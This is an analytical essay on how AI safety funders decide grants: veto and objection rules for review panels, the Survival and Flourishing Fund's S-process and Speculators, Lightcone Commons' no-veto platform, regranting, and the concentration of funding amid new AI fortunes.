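When most of a panel's nine members can see the danger, requiring three objections to block a grant works well. A lone objection is weak evidence, because eight people who would probably have noticed a danger did not object. Suppose the panel sees only disputed projects, half of them harmful. After one objection, the odds are about 109 to 1 that the project is good. After two they are about 8 to 1, and after three the project is more likely harmful than good. Blocking on one objection therefore makes sense only if a harmful project would do more than about 109 times as much damage as a good one does good. For blocking on two objections, the threshold is about 8 times.

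A rule of three fails when only one member understands the danger. For those cases, the panel could give its specialist a veto limited to their own subject. Suppose a biosecurity expert objects to every dangerous biology project and wrongly objects to 10% of good ones. The expert's veto would block all of those projects, whereas requiring two objections from the whole panel would block fewer of the dangerous ones (57%) and more of the good ones (23%).

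The figures in the second column change if members copy each other. If all nine follow a single opinion half the time, a rule that one objection is enough blocks 36% of good projects instead of 61%, but a rule that requires three blocks 8% instead of 5%.

Abstentions also make a grant harder to approve when a panel counts approvals, but not when it counts objections. If all nine members vote, requiring three objections to block a grant is the same as requiring seven approvals to make it. But if four members abstain because they don't know the subject, the project can't get seven approvals, while under the objection rule it passes unless three of the other five oppose it. A panel whose members know different fields should therefore count objections.

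### The Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the grant rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and helps carry out the grants. It can decline to facilitate a grant. According to SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC is most likely to do so when it believes the risks outweigh the benefits.

In 2026 SFC invited outside organisations to advise it on grants whose overall effect people disputed, and nine accepted. Four agreed to let SFC name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC asked participants to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and to answer "positive", "negative" or "abstain", with any comments. If all the proposed grants came from the main round, which had about 200 applications, roughly one application in six was in dispute.

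SFC at first told the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s evaluators and Speculators (the people with budgets for quick grants) that the panel would vote to approve or veto these grants. It later said this was a miscommunication caused by confusion inside the company, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. SFF now describes the panel's opinions as non-binding and gives the panel no formal role in its grant procedure.

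Manifund quotes a 9 September 2026 update in which Ashkie wrote that the round's process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that SFC had not facilitated some applications that evaluators had recommended. SFC also said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. Manifund describes the panel as a response to the round's problems, but the mistaken early messages suggest that the panel also helped cause them.

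Some of the evaluators' complaints are public. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one evaluator wrote that confusing new eligibility rules, including some meant to stop advocacy projects from taking a large fraction of the money, wasted evaluation time and left many people uncertain. In the discussion below, another evaluator from the same round agreed and added that SFF had suggested waiting to write about their greatest concern until it settled a policy in September. Neither evaluator mentioned the panel, so their complaints may have been mainly about the eligibility rules.

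A veto would understandably have troubled evaluators. SFF's procedure normally lets one enthusiastic evaluator direct money to a project that colleagues dislike. A panel veto would have reversed that for the disputed grants, after evaluators had already done much of their work. SFC expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours, and several spent more.

The correction made a large difference to the risk of wrong rejections. If a single objection had been enough to block a project, and each of nine members had independently objected to good projects 10% of the time, the panel would have blocked about 18 of every 30 good projects. Because the panel only advises, SFC makes the decision and can discount a lone objection or act on it if the reasons are convincing.

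But the final decision then depends on one company's outlook. If SFC is too quick to conclude that blunt campaigning coarsens debate, it will refuse many advocacy projects for the same mistaken reason, even if a varied group of evaluators recommended them. Nine outside opinions can correct this only if SFC is willing to follow them when they are more favourable than its own.

### Lightcone Commons' rule against blocking

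Under the rules Habryka (2026) set out for his grant platform in *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators may recommend money for anyone, and neither they nor the funders have a mechanism for blocking another funder's grant.

Habryka wants people who disagree strongly to criticise one another's plans and still share the cost of projects they all like. Vetoes would make that difficult. If each of the eight funders on the tentative list for the first round independently vetoed a random 10% of projects, 57% would receive at least one veto. Funders with opposing politics would also have a reason to block one another's favourites, and the surviving projects would mostly be ones that offended nobody.

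*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a related reason for a neutral platform. Mowshowitz, an evaluator for both SFF and Lightcone Commons, expects many new donors to give through cautious, bureaucratic organisations that make correlated mistakes and miss small or strange opportunities. On its website, Lightcone Commons also criticises funders who police grantees' associations and reputations because they care more about good publicity than results. A platform with vetoes would let such funders block other donors' grants too.

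SFC keeps a right of refusal because it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make. On this view, a company that thinks a project will hurt people should not have to draw up the paperwork for it. SFC expects AI-related grants to carry more severe risks if events around AI become more chaotic. In that case, it plans to refuse more grants and consult the panel more often.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different acts. A funder can refuse to take part in a grant without having any power over other people's grants. Lightcone Commons makes a similar distinction. It will process grants for funders through a nonprofit and a company. Habryka promises to do his best to make whatever grants funders want, but he reserves the right to refuse any grant. If he refuses, the funder can pay the applicant from their own bank account or charitable fund.

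So the two organisations differ less in formal power than their descriptions suggest. In practice, they differ in how often they expect to refuse a grant and in whether a funder can easily pay without them. Lightcone Commons tells funders about that option before they join. SFF's two funders could presumably also pay an applicant whom SFC had turned down, but an applicant can't count on it.

Lightcone Commons has no veto, so it depends on criticism to stop harmful projects. By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor (someone with a budget for immediate grants) can see each application, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*. Evaluators can comment on one another's reasoning and publish the order in which they would fund projects. Funders who think an evaluator is reckless can give that person less money to direct.

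This openness is limited, because evaluators can restrict who sees their written assessments and need not attend meetings, talk to one another or read every application. This saves time, but the one evaluator who would recognise a danger may never open the application. A project worth −1 has a 92.5% chance of winning over at least one of fifteen independent judges, and the platform had fifteen confirmed evaluators by November 2026. The true risk is lower if only a few of them consider each project or if they listen to one another. The first round's grants were decided only recently, so it is too early to judge how well criticism works.

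The platform could reduce this risk without adding a veto. An evaluator who believed a project would cause severe harm could flag it, which would pause payment for two weeks. Anyone who still wanted to fund the project would have to answer the concern in writing, and could then go ahead. This would delay a good project by two weeks at most, and an overoptimistic funder would hear the strongest objection before paying.

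### How blocking goes wrong

Panel members may compete with the applicants they judge. SFC chose organisations it had previously worked with or recommended for funding, and it especially values advice from those active in the applicant's own area. These organisations know the subject best, but they may also want money from the same donors.

A few biased members can block many good projects. Suppose three of the nine members compete with an applicant and object to good projects 40% of the time instead of 10%. If three objections are enough to block a grant, the panel then blocks 25% of good projects instead of 5%. If the three withdraw and the rule stays the same, the figure falls below 2%. But the six remaining members catch only 82% of the harmful projects whose danger most members can see, compared with about 97% before. The panel can guard against both problems by requiring members to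 declare conflicts in writing, letting the others decide who withdraws, and bringing in substitutes with no stake in the result.

Applicants cannot correct mistakes in objections they never see. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, SFC usually tells evaluators and Speculators how many panel members were for and against a grant, but shows individual answers only to its own staff and the funders. The aim is to let organisations speak freely, even when an honest answer could make an enemy. But the Fund also gives no feedback to those it does not recommend, so an applicant who lost a grant because a panel member misread the plan might never find out why.

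A better rule would require objectors to write down their reasons, and the organisers would send the substance of those reasons to the applicant without naming the objector. The applicant could reply within a week. If replies removed half of the mistaken objections, the chance of blocking a good project would fall from 61% to 37% when one objection is enough, and from 5% to less than 1% when three are needed. The organisers could still withhold details that would reveal a method of attack or identify someone who had complained in confidence.

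Members may also veto a project because they dislike it or think it is a waste of money. The ordinary process already leaves weak projects unfunded, so organisers should limit vetoes to named kinds of harm, such as publishing a dangerous method or encouraging violence. SFC's rule about violence is fairly clear, but its rule about coarsening debate depends much more on personal judgment, because almost any forceful campaign will seem inflammatory to its opponents. Organisers could require an objector to say who would be harmed, how, and what evidence supports the prediction.

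They should also ask what change would remove the objection. An objector to the $300,000 security project might accept publication after software makers had time to repair the flaws the method exposed, and the researchers could then be funded on that condition. Limiting the number of vetoes would also discourage casual use. If each of nine members had two vetoes for a batch of 35 applications, together they could block at most 18, and they would have to save their vetoes for the worst cases.

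Delay can block a grant even when nobody formally objects, because an organisation with three months of savings might close while it waits. Applications for SFF's 2026 main round closed on 22 April, and SFF announced its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. Disputes over blocking can explain only part of that time, since *SFF is very suboptimal* treats five months as normal for the process.

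The safeguard is a deadline, with a stated rule for what happens if nobody replies in time. A student stipend should go ahead if nobody has replied after two weeks. For a project that could do severe and lasting harm, payment should wait until someone with the right expertise has replied. Before applications open, the organisers should also announce who may object, on what grounds and with what effect. They should check for forbidden kinds of project before evaluators start reading, so that evaluators spend less time on projects the processing body would refuse anyway.

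Quick grants reduce the delay but make it more likely that an objection will come after money has been paid. SFF's Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, months before the main recommendations. Manifund reports that on 3 October SFF withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable. The funders would not pay the rest, but an earlier quick grant had already gone out. If a project might do serious harm, any objection has to come before the first payment, even a small one.

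Late withdrawals also make it hard for grantees to plan. On Lightcone Commons, funders can change their minds until they lock in their final amounts, and then have two months to pay. Anyone who fails to pay is barred from all later rounds, and Habryka promises to look for replacement money for the affected organisations.

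## Dividing money among independent evaluators

A donor can get several independent judgments by letting different people direct parts of the same fortune. A project that one adviser wrongly rejects can then get funding from another, although all the money still disappears at once if the donor goes bankrupt. AI safety funders do this in two ways. In an S-process, a panel of evaluators assesses the same applications, and software combines their views into grants. In regranting, individuals receive budgets and decide for themselves which grants to make.

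### From value curves to grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-process, short for "simulation process". SFF's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, chooses people he thinks will judge well. In 2025 there were twelve, six on a general Main Track and three on each of two smaller tracks, Freedom and Fairness.

Each evaluator draws a value curve for an applicant, showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve usually falls, because the first $100,000 might pay for a key researcher and the fifth $100,000 for something less urgent. The evaluators then discuss the applications and revise their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values each further dollar a given evaluator directs. The software uses both sets of curves to simulate many ways of dividing the money. Mowshowitz describes a simulation in which everyone takes turns giving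 to whichever opportunity they value most at that point. The funder looks at the results, adjusts his trust in the evaluators, and can change the final amounts.

Suppose a funder lets two evaluators, Ines and Tom, direct $300,000 each. A security lab, a law institute and a training course have applied. Ines values the first dollar to the lab at 4 and to the course at 2, and sees no value in the institute. Tom values the first dollar to the institute at 3 and to the course at 2, and sees no value in the lab. Each of these values falls by 1 for every $100,000 the project receives, whoever pays.

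Tom starts with the institute. After giving it $100,000, he values further funding for it no more than funding for the course, so he divides his remaining $200,000 equally between them. Ines prefers funding the lab to funding the course until her money runs out, so she gives the lab everything. The course gets $100,000 from Tom and nothing from Ines, although she values it as much as he does. An evaluator who gives nothing to a project may therefore think well of it and have left others to fund it.

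| Money directed by Ines and Tom | Security lab | Law institute | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 and $300,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $400,000 and $200,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $500,000 and $100,000 | $350,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |

If the funder moves $100,000 from Tom to Ines, no project gains or loses, because Ines takes over paying for the course. If he moves another $100,000, the institute loses half its grant, because only Tom supports it. A project that only one evaluator supports depends heavily on how much the funder trusts that evaluator.

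SFF also adds a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves average everyone's views equally. Averaging favours projects with broad support over one person's favourite. In the example, the first dollar would be valued at 2 for the lab, 2 for the course and 1.5 for the institute. With $100,000 to spend, the simulated evaluator would give the lab about $67,000, the course about $33,000 and the institute nothing.

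According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the S-process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that please everyone. This is similar to the single-champion rule in venture capital. Evaluators who object to a recommended grant can publicly disendorse it, which adds an asterisk to the published list but does not remove the grant.

Other donors can reuse the evaluators' curves because they usually continue past the point where the money runs out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* reran the simulation with an extra $5 million to show outside donors where more money would go.

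### Splitting the cost of a shared favourite

When several funders like the same project, each has a reason to wait for the others to pay, because a donor who goes last keeps more money for projects that nobody else supports. Lightcone Commons contrasts this with investing, where the first backers get the best price.

On the platform, funders and evaluators each write a funding order, which lists the projects they would pay for and in what sequence. When several of them want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets.

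Suppose one party has $300,000 and wants a project to get up to $100,000. Another has $100,000 and wants it to get up to $150,000. Both support the first $100,000, so the larger party pays $75,000 of it and the smaller pays $25,000. Only the smaller party supports the last $50,000, so it pays all of that. The smaller party has spent three-quarters of its budget on the project, while the larger has spent a quarter.

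The larger party could still gain by hiding its interest. If it left the project off its list, it would save $75,000, and the smaller party might put its whole $100,000 into the project, in which case the project would lose only a third of its money. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system to some extent, but thinks they cannot do it without making it obvious. That seems likely for a funder with well-known tastes, whose omission would look odd, but a newcomer could hide its interest more easily.

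Under the same rule, two funders who both want to follow one evaluator contribute to that evaluator's budget in proportion to their own budgets. If any funder changes an amount or an order, all the others may respond, and the round ends only when every funder has approved the result. If the funders get stuck in a cycle of changes, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so an evaluator earns $60,000 on $3 million. This fee helps attract busy people with relevant expertise, but it also pays them for winning funders' confidence, even when their judgments are wrong.

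### How far the evaluators disagreed in 2025

SFF's published results for 2025 show how much each track and the averaged evaluator gave to each of 88 grants. The table below counts how many of the three tracks contributed to each grant.

| Tracks that contributed | Grants | Total recommended | Grants the averaged evaluator also funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33 | $5.5m | 3 (9%) |
| Two | 46 | $24.6m | 22 (48%) |
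| Three | 9 | $4.3m | 6 (67%) |

More than a third of the recipients got money from only one track. The Freedom Track alone funded nineteen of them, the Main Track eleven and the Fairness Track three. These grants tended to be small, averaging about $166,000, compared with about $535,000 for grants that two tracks funded. The averaged evaluator supported only three of the 33 recipients, so many of them might have got nothing if it had allocated the same money alone.

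Counting how many tracks funded each project understates how often one track supplied nearly all the money, because some second contributions were tiny. The Freedom Track gave PIBBSS, a research and training organisation, $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000, and the Main Track gave the other $12,000. One track provided at least 90% of the money in 46 of the 88 grants, which were worth $14.5 million, or 42% of the total.

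FAR AI, a research organisation, shows the opposite pattern. It got $243,000 from the three tracks combined and $676,000 from the averaged evaluator. Apparently many evaluators thought it worth funding, but few ranked it near the top. A system that relied only on champions would have given it much less.

These figures measure disagreement imperfectly. As with Ines and the training course, a track that gave nothing may have liked a project that others had already funded. The Fairness Track directed only $1.8 million, so its money ran out early. Each track also contained several people, so a grant from one track may have had two or three supporters. A better measure would compare the evaluators' curves from before any discussion. SFF lets evaluators share their own curves, provided they protect colleagues who want to stay anonymous.

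Evaluators publicly disendorsed two grants, each of which came from a single track. At least one evaluator disendorsed $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology, which the Freedom Track supported. At least two disendorsed $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, which got $559,000 from the Main Track and $108,000 from the averaged evaluator. An average can therefore support a project that some panel members strongly oppose, if enough others like it.

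SFF brought in some outside judgment through matching pledges, which pay out only if a grantee raises money elsewhere. The 2025 list contains $8.83 million of these pledges, and grantees would need to raise about $15.4 million from other donors to claim them all. FAR AI had to raise $4 for each dollar of its pledge, while the Flourishing Future Foundation had to raise about 33 cents. A pledge makes a grant depend on people the funder did not choose, but only if those donors would not have given anyway.

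### Where the money went in 2026

According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended that its two funders give $63.13 million in the 2026 main round, more than twice the top of its estimate of $14 million to $28 million. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a breakdown for an earlier round with the same three tracks.

| Round | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Averaged evaluator |
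|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $11.78m (62%) | $3.29m (17%) | $2.26m (12%) | $1.69m (9%) |
| 2025 | $14.97m (44%) | $13.99m (41%) | $1.80m (5%) | $3.58m (10%) |
| 2026 | $13.49m (21%) | $31.22m (49%) | $8.02m (13%) | $10.40m (16%) |

SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2026. The track's three evaluators directed an average of $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million for each of the six on the Main Track. These proportions depend on how much the funders value each evaluator's recommendations, not on a split fixed by the design.

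The formula for the effective number of funders can also measure how evenly the money was spread across evaluators. SFF does not publish how much each evaluator directed, but if the members of each track directed equal amounts, the twelve human evaluators in 2025 were equivalent to 9.1 people with equal budgets, and the 2026 figure was 7.4. Unequal amounts within a track would lower both figures. The effective number of evaluators therefore probably fell from 2025 to 2026, while the amount of money nearly doubled.

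The funders may have had good reason for this, if the Freedom Track's evaluators made better arguments. But it means that a panel's size is a poor guide to how many people's judgments determine where the money goes. To guarantee some variety, a funder could promise each of twelve evaluators at least 5% of the money and divide the other 40% according to how much it trusts each of them. Even if one person got all of that 40%, the panel would still be equivalent to 4.3 equal evaluators, whereas without a guarantee it could be equivalent to only one.

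### Regranting

In regranting, a person with a budget finds a project, decides to fund it and pays, often within days. There is no common pool of applications or joint calculation.

The FTX Future Fund made the method prominent in AI safety in 2022, when it gave people outside the fund budgets to make their own grants. They may have judged grants independently, but their budgets all came from one fund and disappeared when FTX collapsed.

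Manifund continues the practice with regrantors who publish their grants and reasons, so anyone can object or add money. Lyptus Research, a new AI safety group in Sydney, raised $150,000 on the platform, all from one regrantor, Joel Becker. Lightcone Infrastructure raised $135,000 from four regrantors and another $103,000 from other donors, according to Manifund. Both patterns are useful, since a new group may know only one person who can vouch for it, while an established one can collect several opinions.

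SFF's version is larger. Its Speculators control about $20 million in total, up from $4 million when the programme began. They also act as gatekeepers, because a Speculation Grant guarantees an applicant a place in the next S-process round. Evaluators can admit applicants without one, but Manifund reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a grant.

SFF deducts these early payments from the later recommendation, so comparing the two amounts gives a rough check on the Speculators' judgment. Speculators had already paid about $6.7 million to organisations on the list of 88 grants for 2025. Evaluators later recommended at least as much for most of these organisations, but less in seven cases. These overpayments came to $0.59 million, or 9% of the early money. That figure understates the total, because the list leaves out any organisation that received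 an early grant but no later recommendation.

*Lightcone Commons* builds this check into the budgets of its direct grantors. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 of the new award goes back into the grantor's budget. Funders can also repay part of a grant that nearly qualified, or give more money to grantors whose projects turn out well.

If each round repays a share r of what a grantor spent in the previous round, a budget of B can support B/(1 − r) in grants over many rounds. A budget of $100,000 supports $200,000 in grants if half is repaid, and $1 million if 90% is repaid. Grantors with a good record therefore gain influence without anyone voting for them.

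The drawback is that the record measures agreement with the evaluators. After repayment, a $10,000 grant costs the grantor's budget an average of $1,000 if the project has a 90% chance of later support, and $8,000 if it has a 20% chance. Grantors who want to preserve their budgets will learn to predict the evaluators' tastes, but regranting is most valuable for projects the evaluators would miss. Funders could reserve part of each budget for grants with no repayment and judge those by their results two or three years later.

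Direct grants also carry the full risk of the unilateralist's curse. On Lightcone Commons, each funder chooses how much review these grants get, from personal review to none. A sensible default would be to fund stipends and small projects immediately, but require personal review for anything that publishes a dangerous method.

### Complaints from inside the 2026 round

An overworked panel offers less independent judgment, and SFF's evaluators have criticized their workload. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes a request to rate interest in 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or about 20 seconds each. The evaluator who wrote it believed they had read no application in full, and said colleagues often worked from AI summaries.

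SFC, the company that runs the round, replied in the comments that evaluators had to skim about 200 applications but form opinions on only 50. It said they could divide the work by claiming applications for closer study. Evaluators had about 120 applications to skim the year before, and the rest of the required work had not changed.

Even by the company's account, most applications got few careful readings. If each of the twelve evaluators studied 50 of the 200 applications, each application had three serious readers on average. If those three readers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, they were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The other nine evaluators could do little more than react to someone else's notes.

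The evaluator also thought colleagues often lacked the information that professional grantmakers have, and paid too little attention to how many months of savings an applicant had and whether Good Ventures would pay if SFF did not. Both facts affect how much is lost when a project is wrongly rejected. An evaluator who funds a project that Good Ventures would have supported anyway uses money that a project with no other backer needed.

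Some value curves did not match their owners' views. One experienced evaluator's curves initially gave no value to funding any organisation beyond $1.7 million. After a colleague disagreed, this person raised the limit for some applicants. An evaluator from the round suspected that this referred to them and thought the figure had made more sense in context, but endorsed the post's criticisms as a whole. Matching pledges caused more confusion. SFC explained the details only at the end, and several people probably left the settings at their defaults. If they did, the software counted the same arbitrary number as each person's considered opinion, which introduced a correlated error.

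SFC also said it had logged one case of the software reverting a note and three of it cutting a note short, and it offered to restore them. It answered the complaint about five-month waits by saying that Speculation Grants exist to get money out faster. It resisted calls for a much shorter application form because that would attract more low-effort applications to an already crowded round. It promised to interview evaluators and improve the tools.

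Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds, considered the specific criticisms valid but remained positive about SFF overall. The 2026 round had better tools, more money and much stronger applicants than earlier rounds. But he sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours, and with over 200 applications he thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He expects Lightcone Commons to help because evaluators there can ignore subjects they do not know.

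The two accounts differ more in what they compare SFF with than in the facts. The critic guessed that SFF's grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget, but still called SFF substantially good compared with having nothing in its place. Both accounts are impressions from people who took part, and nobody has yet compared the results of SFF's grants with those of another funder.

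### Panel or foundation

A donor could instead give the money to a foundation with permanent staff and broad instructions. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* lists the advantages such a foundation has over a panel of evaluators. Its staff can act quickly, keep sensitive grants private and follow the same organisation for years. They can also offer money on condition that a grantee changes its plans, while an evaluator who may not return next year can only say what changes they would like.

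SFC objected that the post overstated the lack of continuity, because three to six of the six to twelve evaluators typically return each year, and the company's staff and the Speculators remain. A commenter made a stronger argument for foundations, which can decide that a project should exist and then recruit people to do it, while someone hired for three months cannot promise the money. Another participant, who does this kind of grantmaking in reproductive genetics, said each such grant takes at least days of work, and more often weeks or months, much of it wasted if there is no budget to fund the project.

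The post also questions whether a panel protects a donor from flattery, since evaluators who compete for the donor's trust have reason to say what the donor wants to hear. Habryka answered that the main protection is that evaluators with different outlooks will point out each other's mistakes, whereas foundation staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front to the donor.

His answer is persuasive about individual grants, where rivals have a reason to look for errors. It is weaker when all the rivals share a belief, or when the donor holds that belief and nobody wants to attack it. A donor could make evaluators more willing to disagree by fixing each one's budget before the discussion starts, since disagreement couldn't then reduce their funding that year. But the donor would lose the chance to learn from the debate whom to trust.

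A foundation can also combine the two models by joining Lightcone Commons as an evaluator and competing with individuals for other people's money. That would keep its staff's long memory and expose their recommendations to outside criticism.

### How independent the judgments are

Dividing one funder's money among several evaluators protects projects against one person's mistake, but the protection weakens wherever the evaluators have something in common, and the same funder chose them all. A funder who chooses people he finds sensible will tend to choose people who think as he does. He then uses his trust curves to give the most money to those he agrees with after hearing the arguments. He could ask critics to nominate a few of the evaluators, or choose some from fields outside AI safety.

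Evaluators may also see the same summary before they form a view. On Lightcone Commons, staff read each application first and rate it from one to five stars. A commenter asked whether this would let the staff's criteria influence where the money goes. It easily could, because an evaluator with hundreds of applications will start with those rated five stars. Hiding the ratings until evaluators have entered a first opinion would keep their judgments more independent. Showing each evaluator a different random selection of low-rated applications would also help reveal what the staff had missed.

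A single enthusiastic evaluator can still get a harmful project funded, but limited money provides some protection. An evaluator with a small budget funds only their favourites, so a harmful project has to look excellent to someone, not just acceptable. The table uses the earlier model, with independent errors and a project worth −1, and assumes that each evaluator funds every project they estimate to be worth more than a certain amount.

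| Lowest estimate that gets money | Chance of a backer, three readers | Chance of a backer, twelve readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 56% |
| 0 | 41% | 88% |

As budgets grow, projects with lower estimates get funded, and the risk of harmful grants rises. SFF's main round nearly doubled in size between 2025 and 2026. Mowshowitz saw better applicants, who would have received some of the extra money, so the funding threshold may not have dropped much. But a funder who doubles an S-process budget should not assume that the error rate will stay the same.

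A funder could keep the single-champion rule for most grants and require money from two evaluators for a short list of risky grant types. With three evaluators and a bar of 0.5, the two-evaluator requirement would cut the chance of funding the harmful project from 19% to about 1%. It would also cut the chance of funding a project worth +1 from 97% to 77%. That reduction is too large for student stipends but reasonable for grants to publish a method of attack.

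## Deciding whether to build more large funders

A donor who got rich from AI can give through the largest funder, back a mid-sized one, start a new one, or choose grants on their own. Suppose the donor has $500 million a year for AI safety, half of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. The table adds that money to the thirteen funders' expected giving for that year.

| Where the $500 million goes | Coefficient's share | Effective number of funders |
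|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the field as it stands) | 54% | 3.0 |
| Through Coefficient | 64% | 2.3 |
| To Longview | 43% | 3.5 |
| To a new funder, or straight to projects | 43% | 4.0 |
| Equally to Longview, Macroscopic, Astralis and AISTOF | 43% | 4.2 |

Giving through Coefficient would undo much of the recent fall in concentration. Backing four existing funders would spread the money slightly more than starting a new one, and would avoid the work of building an organisation. But AISTOF has about one full-time employee and would have to give four times as much as it now plans. The table counts only money, so a new funder that copies Coefficient's decisions counts as fully separate.

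### Promised money and paid grants

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. At the offering price, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). When Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January, it put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth only $21 billion. That estimate was already out of date, but a fivefold rise in ten months suggests that the pledge's value can also fall quickly.

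| Source | Promised or held | What has moved so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion pledge | 4.6 million of Dario Amodei's shares, worth about $380 million, are in donor-advised funds |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, about $70 billion | Anthropic had named no recipients by 21 October |
| Other Anthropic pledges | About 7% of the company, or $100 billion | Many staff cannot give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
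| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | $41 million granted in 2025, and $1 billion approved over eight months of 2026 |

The Anthropic values are rough. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, counts about 1.69 billion shares among the founders, around 10% of the company, so the $112 billion figure implies about $83 a share. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) that, according to Anthropic, the earlier pledges and the new fund would together commit 20% of shares to public benefit. The third row is what remains of that 20%. Amodei no longer owns the shares in his donor-advised funds (accounts for money set aside for charity), but a charity receives nothing until the account makes a grant.

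The OpenAI Foundation shows how slowly a fortune can turn into grants. It granted $41 million in 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That was about 0.02% of its year-end assets. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, adds that the foundation has paid out several hundred million dollars of the $1 billion it approved in 2026.

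Much of this money goes to causes other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. In June the foundation was finalising $130 million of AI resilience grants, which would be 13% of the $1 billion. Even that programme covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

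Anthropic's fund may do little for AI safety either. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company does its safety research in-house, and mentions helping workers who lose out from AI as an example of what the fund might do. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so policy advocates would need other donors.

Still, a small part of these fortunes could fund a grantmaker comparable to Coefficient. If the co-founders gave away 5% of their $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $560 million a year.

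### The case for a second Coefficient

Lewars asks donors to imagine 2027 with either one Coefficient Giving at twice its present size or two at the present size, and he prefers two. Under the 2026 forecasts, giving an extra $1 billion through Coefficient would raise its share to 70% and lower the effective number of funders to 2.0. If a separate organisation gave the same money, each of the two would have a 35% share and the effective number of funders would rise to 3.8.

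He considers funding too concentrated if no other funder could become a grantee's main supporter should the current one leave. Many of Coefficient's grantees are in this position, so one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether an organisation survives. A scandal at the dominant funder would also hurt everyone it supports. He thinks one organisation cannot be good at both $100 million grants and $100,000 ones, because they need different speeds, checks and attitudes to risk.

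He also doubts that the largest funders could spend the new money. Coefficient and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, together directed about $1.4 billion in 2025. Lewars is sceptical that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, which would limit the two to $2.8 billion the next year. A widely shared estimate, which Pollard also cites, puts the new intended giving from AI wealth at $37 billion or more a year. The doubling rule looks too strict for a single programme, since Coefficient's AI commitments are on course to rise from $351 million to about $1 billion in one year. But even if the two funders tripled their giving every year, most of a $37 billion windfall would still be waiting to be spent.

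Lewars does not want Coefficient to shrink. His proposed group of fewer than fifteen large funders could include a foundation for each Anthropic co-founder, alongside much larger versions of Longview and AISTOF. He would start by expanding funders that already give tens of millions, and he suggests anyone with more than $100 million to give should seriously consider creating a new funder.

His advisory firm, Ultra Philanthropy, could gain clients if more donors gave independently. He also manages its global health fund, which gives about $3 million a year. He says the fund could do far more with $50 million to $100 million. He tells readers to discount his advice accordingly. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has the opposite interest but agrees with part of the conclusion. In July he said that Coefficient might grow a lot, but that there was plenty of room for others. He did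 not expect Coefficient to be "overwhelmingly dominant".

### Whether enough grantmakers exist

A new funder needs people who can judge grants, and Coefficient says they are the field's main shortage. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser writes that Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned in a hiring round. When a strong candidate declines, Coefficient frequently hires nobody in their place, and millions of dollars in grants are delayed another year.

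At $30 million per grantmaker, a $500 million funder would need about 17 grantmakers, or two-fifths of the 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams. If it hired all 17 from Coefficient, the field would gain a separate decision-maker but hardly any capacity. Funders have already begun to compete for staff. Manifund reports that Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt had not named a successor or announced awards from two funding calls whose decisions were due that summer, although his departure may not be the reason.

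Several commenters on Muehlhauser's post doubted his account of the shortage. Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 make grants, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which he thought was manageable. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it was better to count everyone who could work in the field if funded. A rejected applicant later posted an email showing that Coefficient had received over 1,500 applications for its grantmaking roles. Many people want these jobs, but we can't tell from the number of applications how many could do them well.

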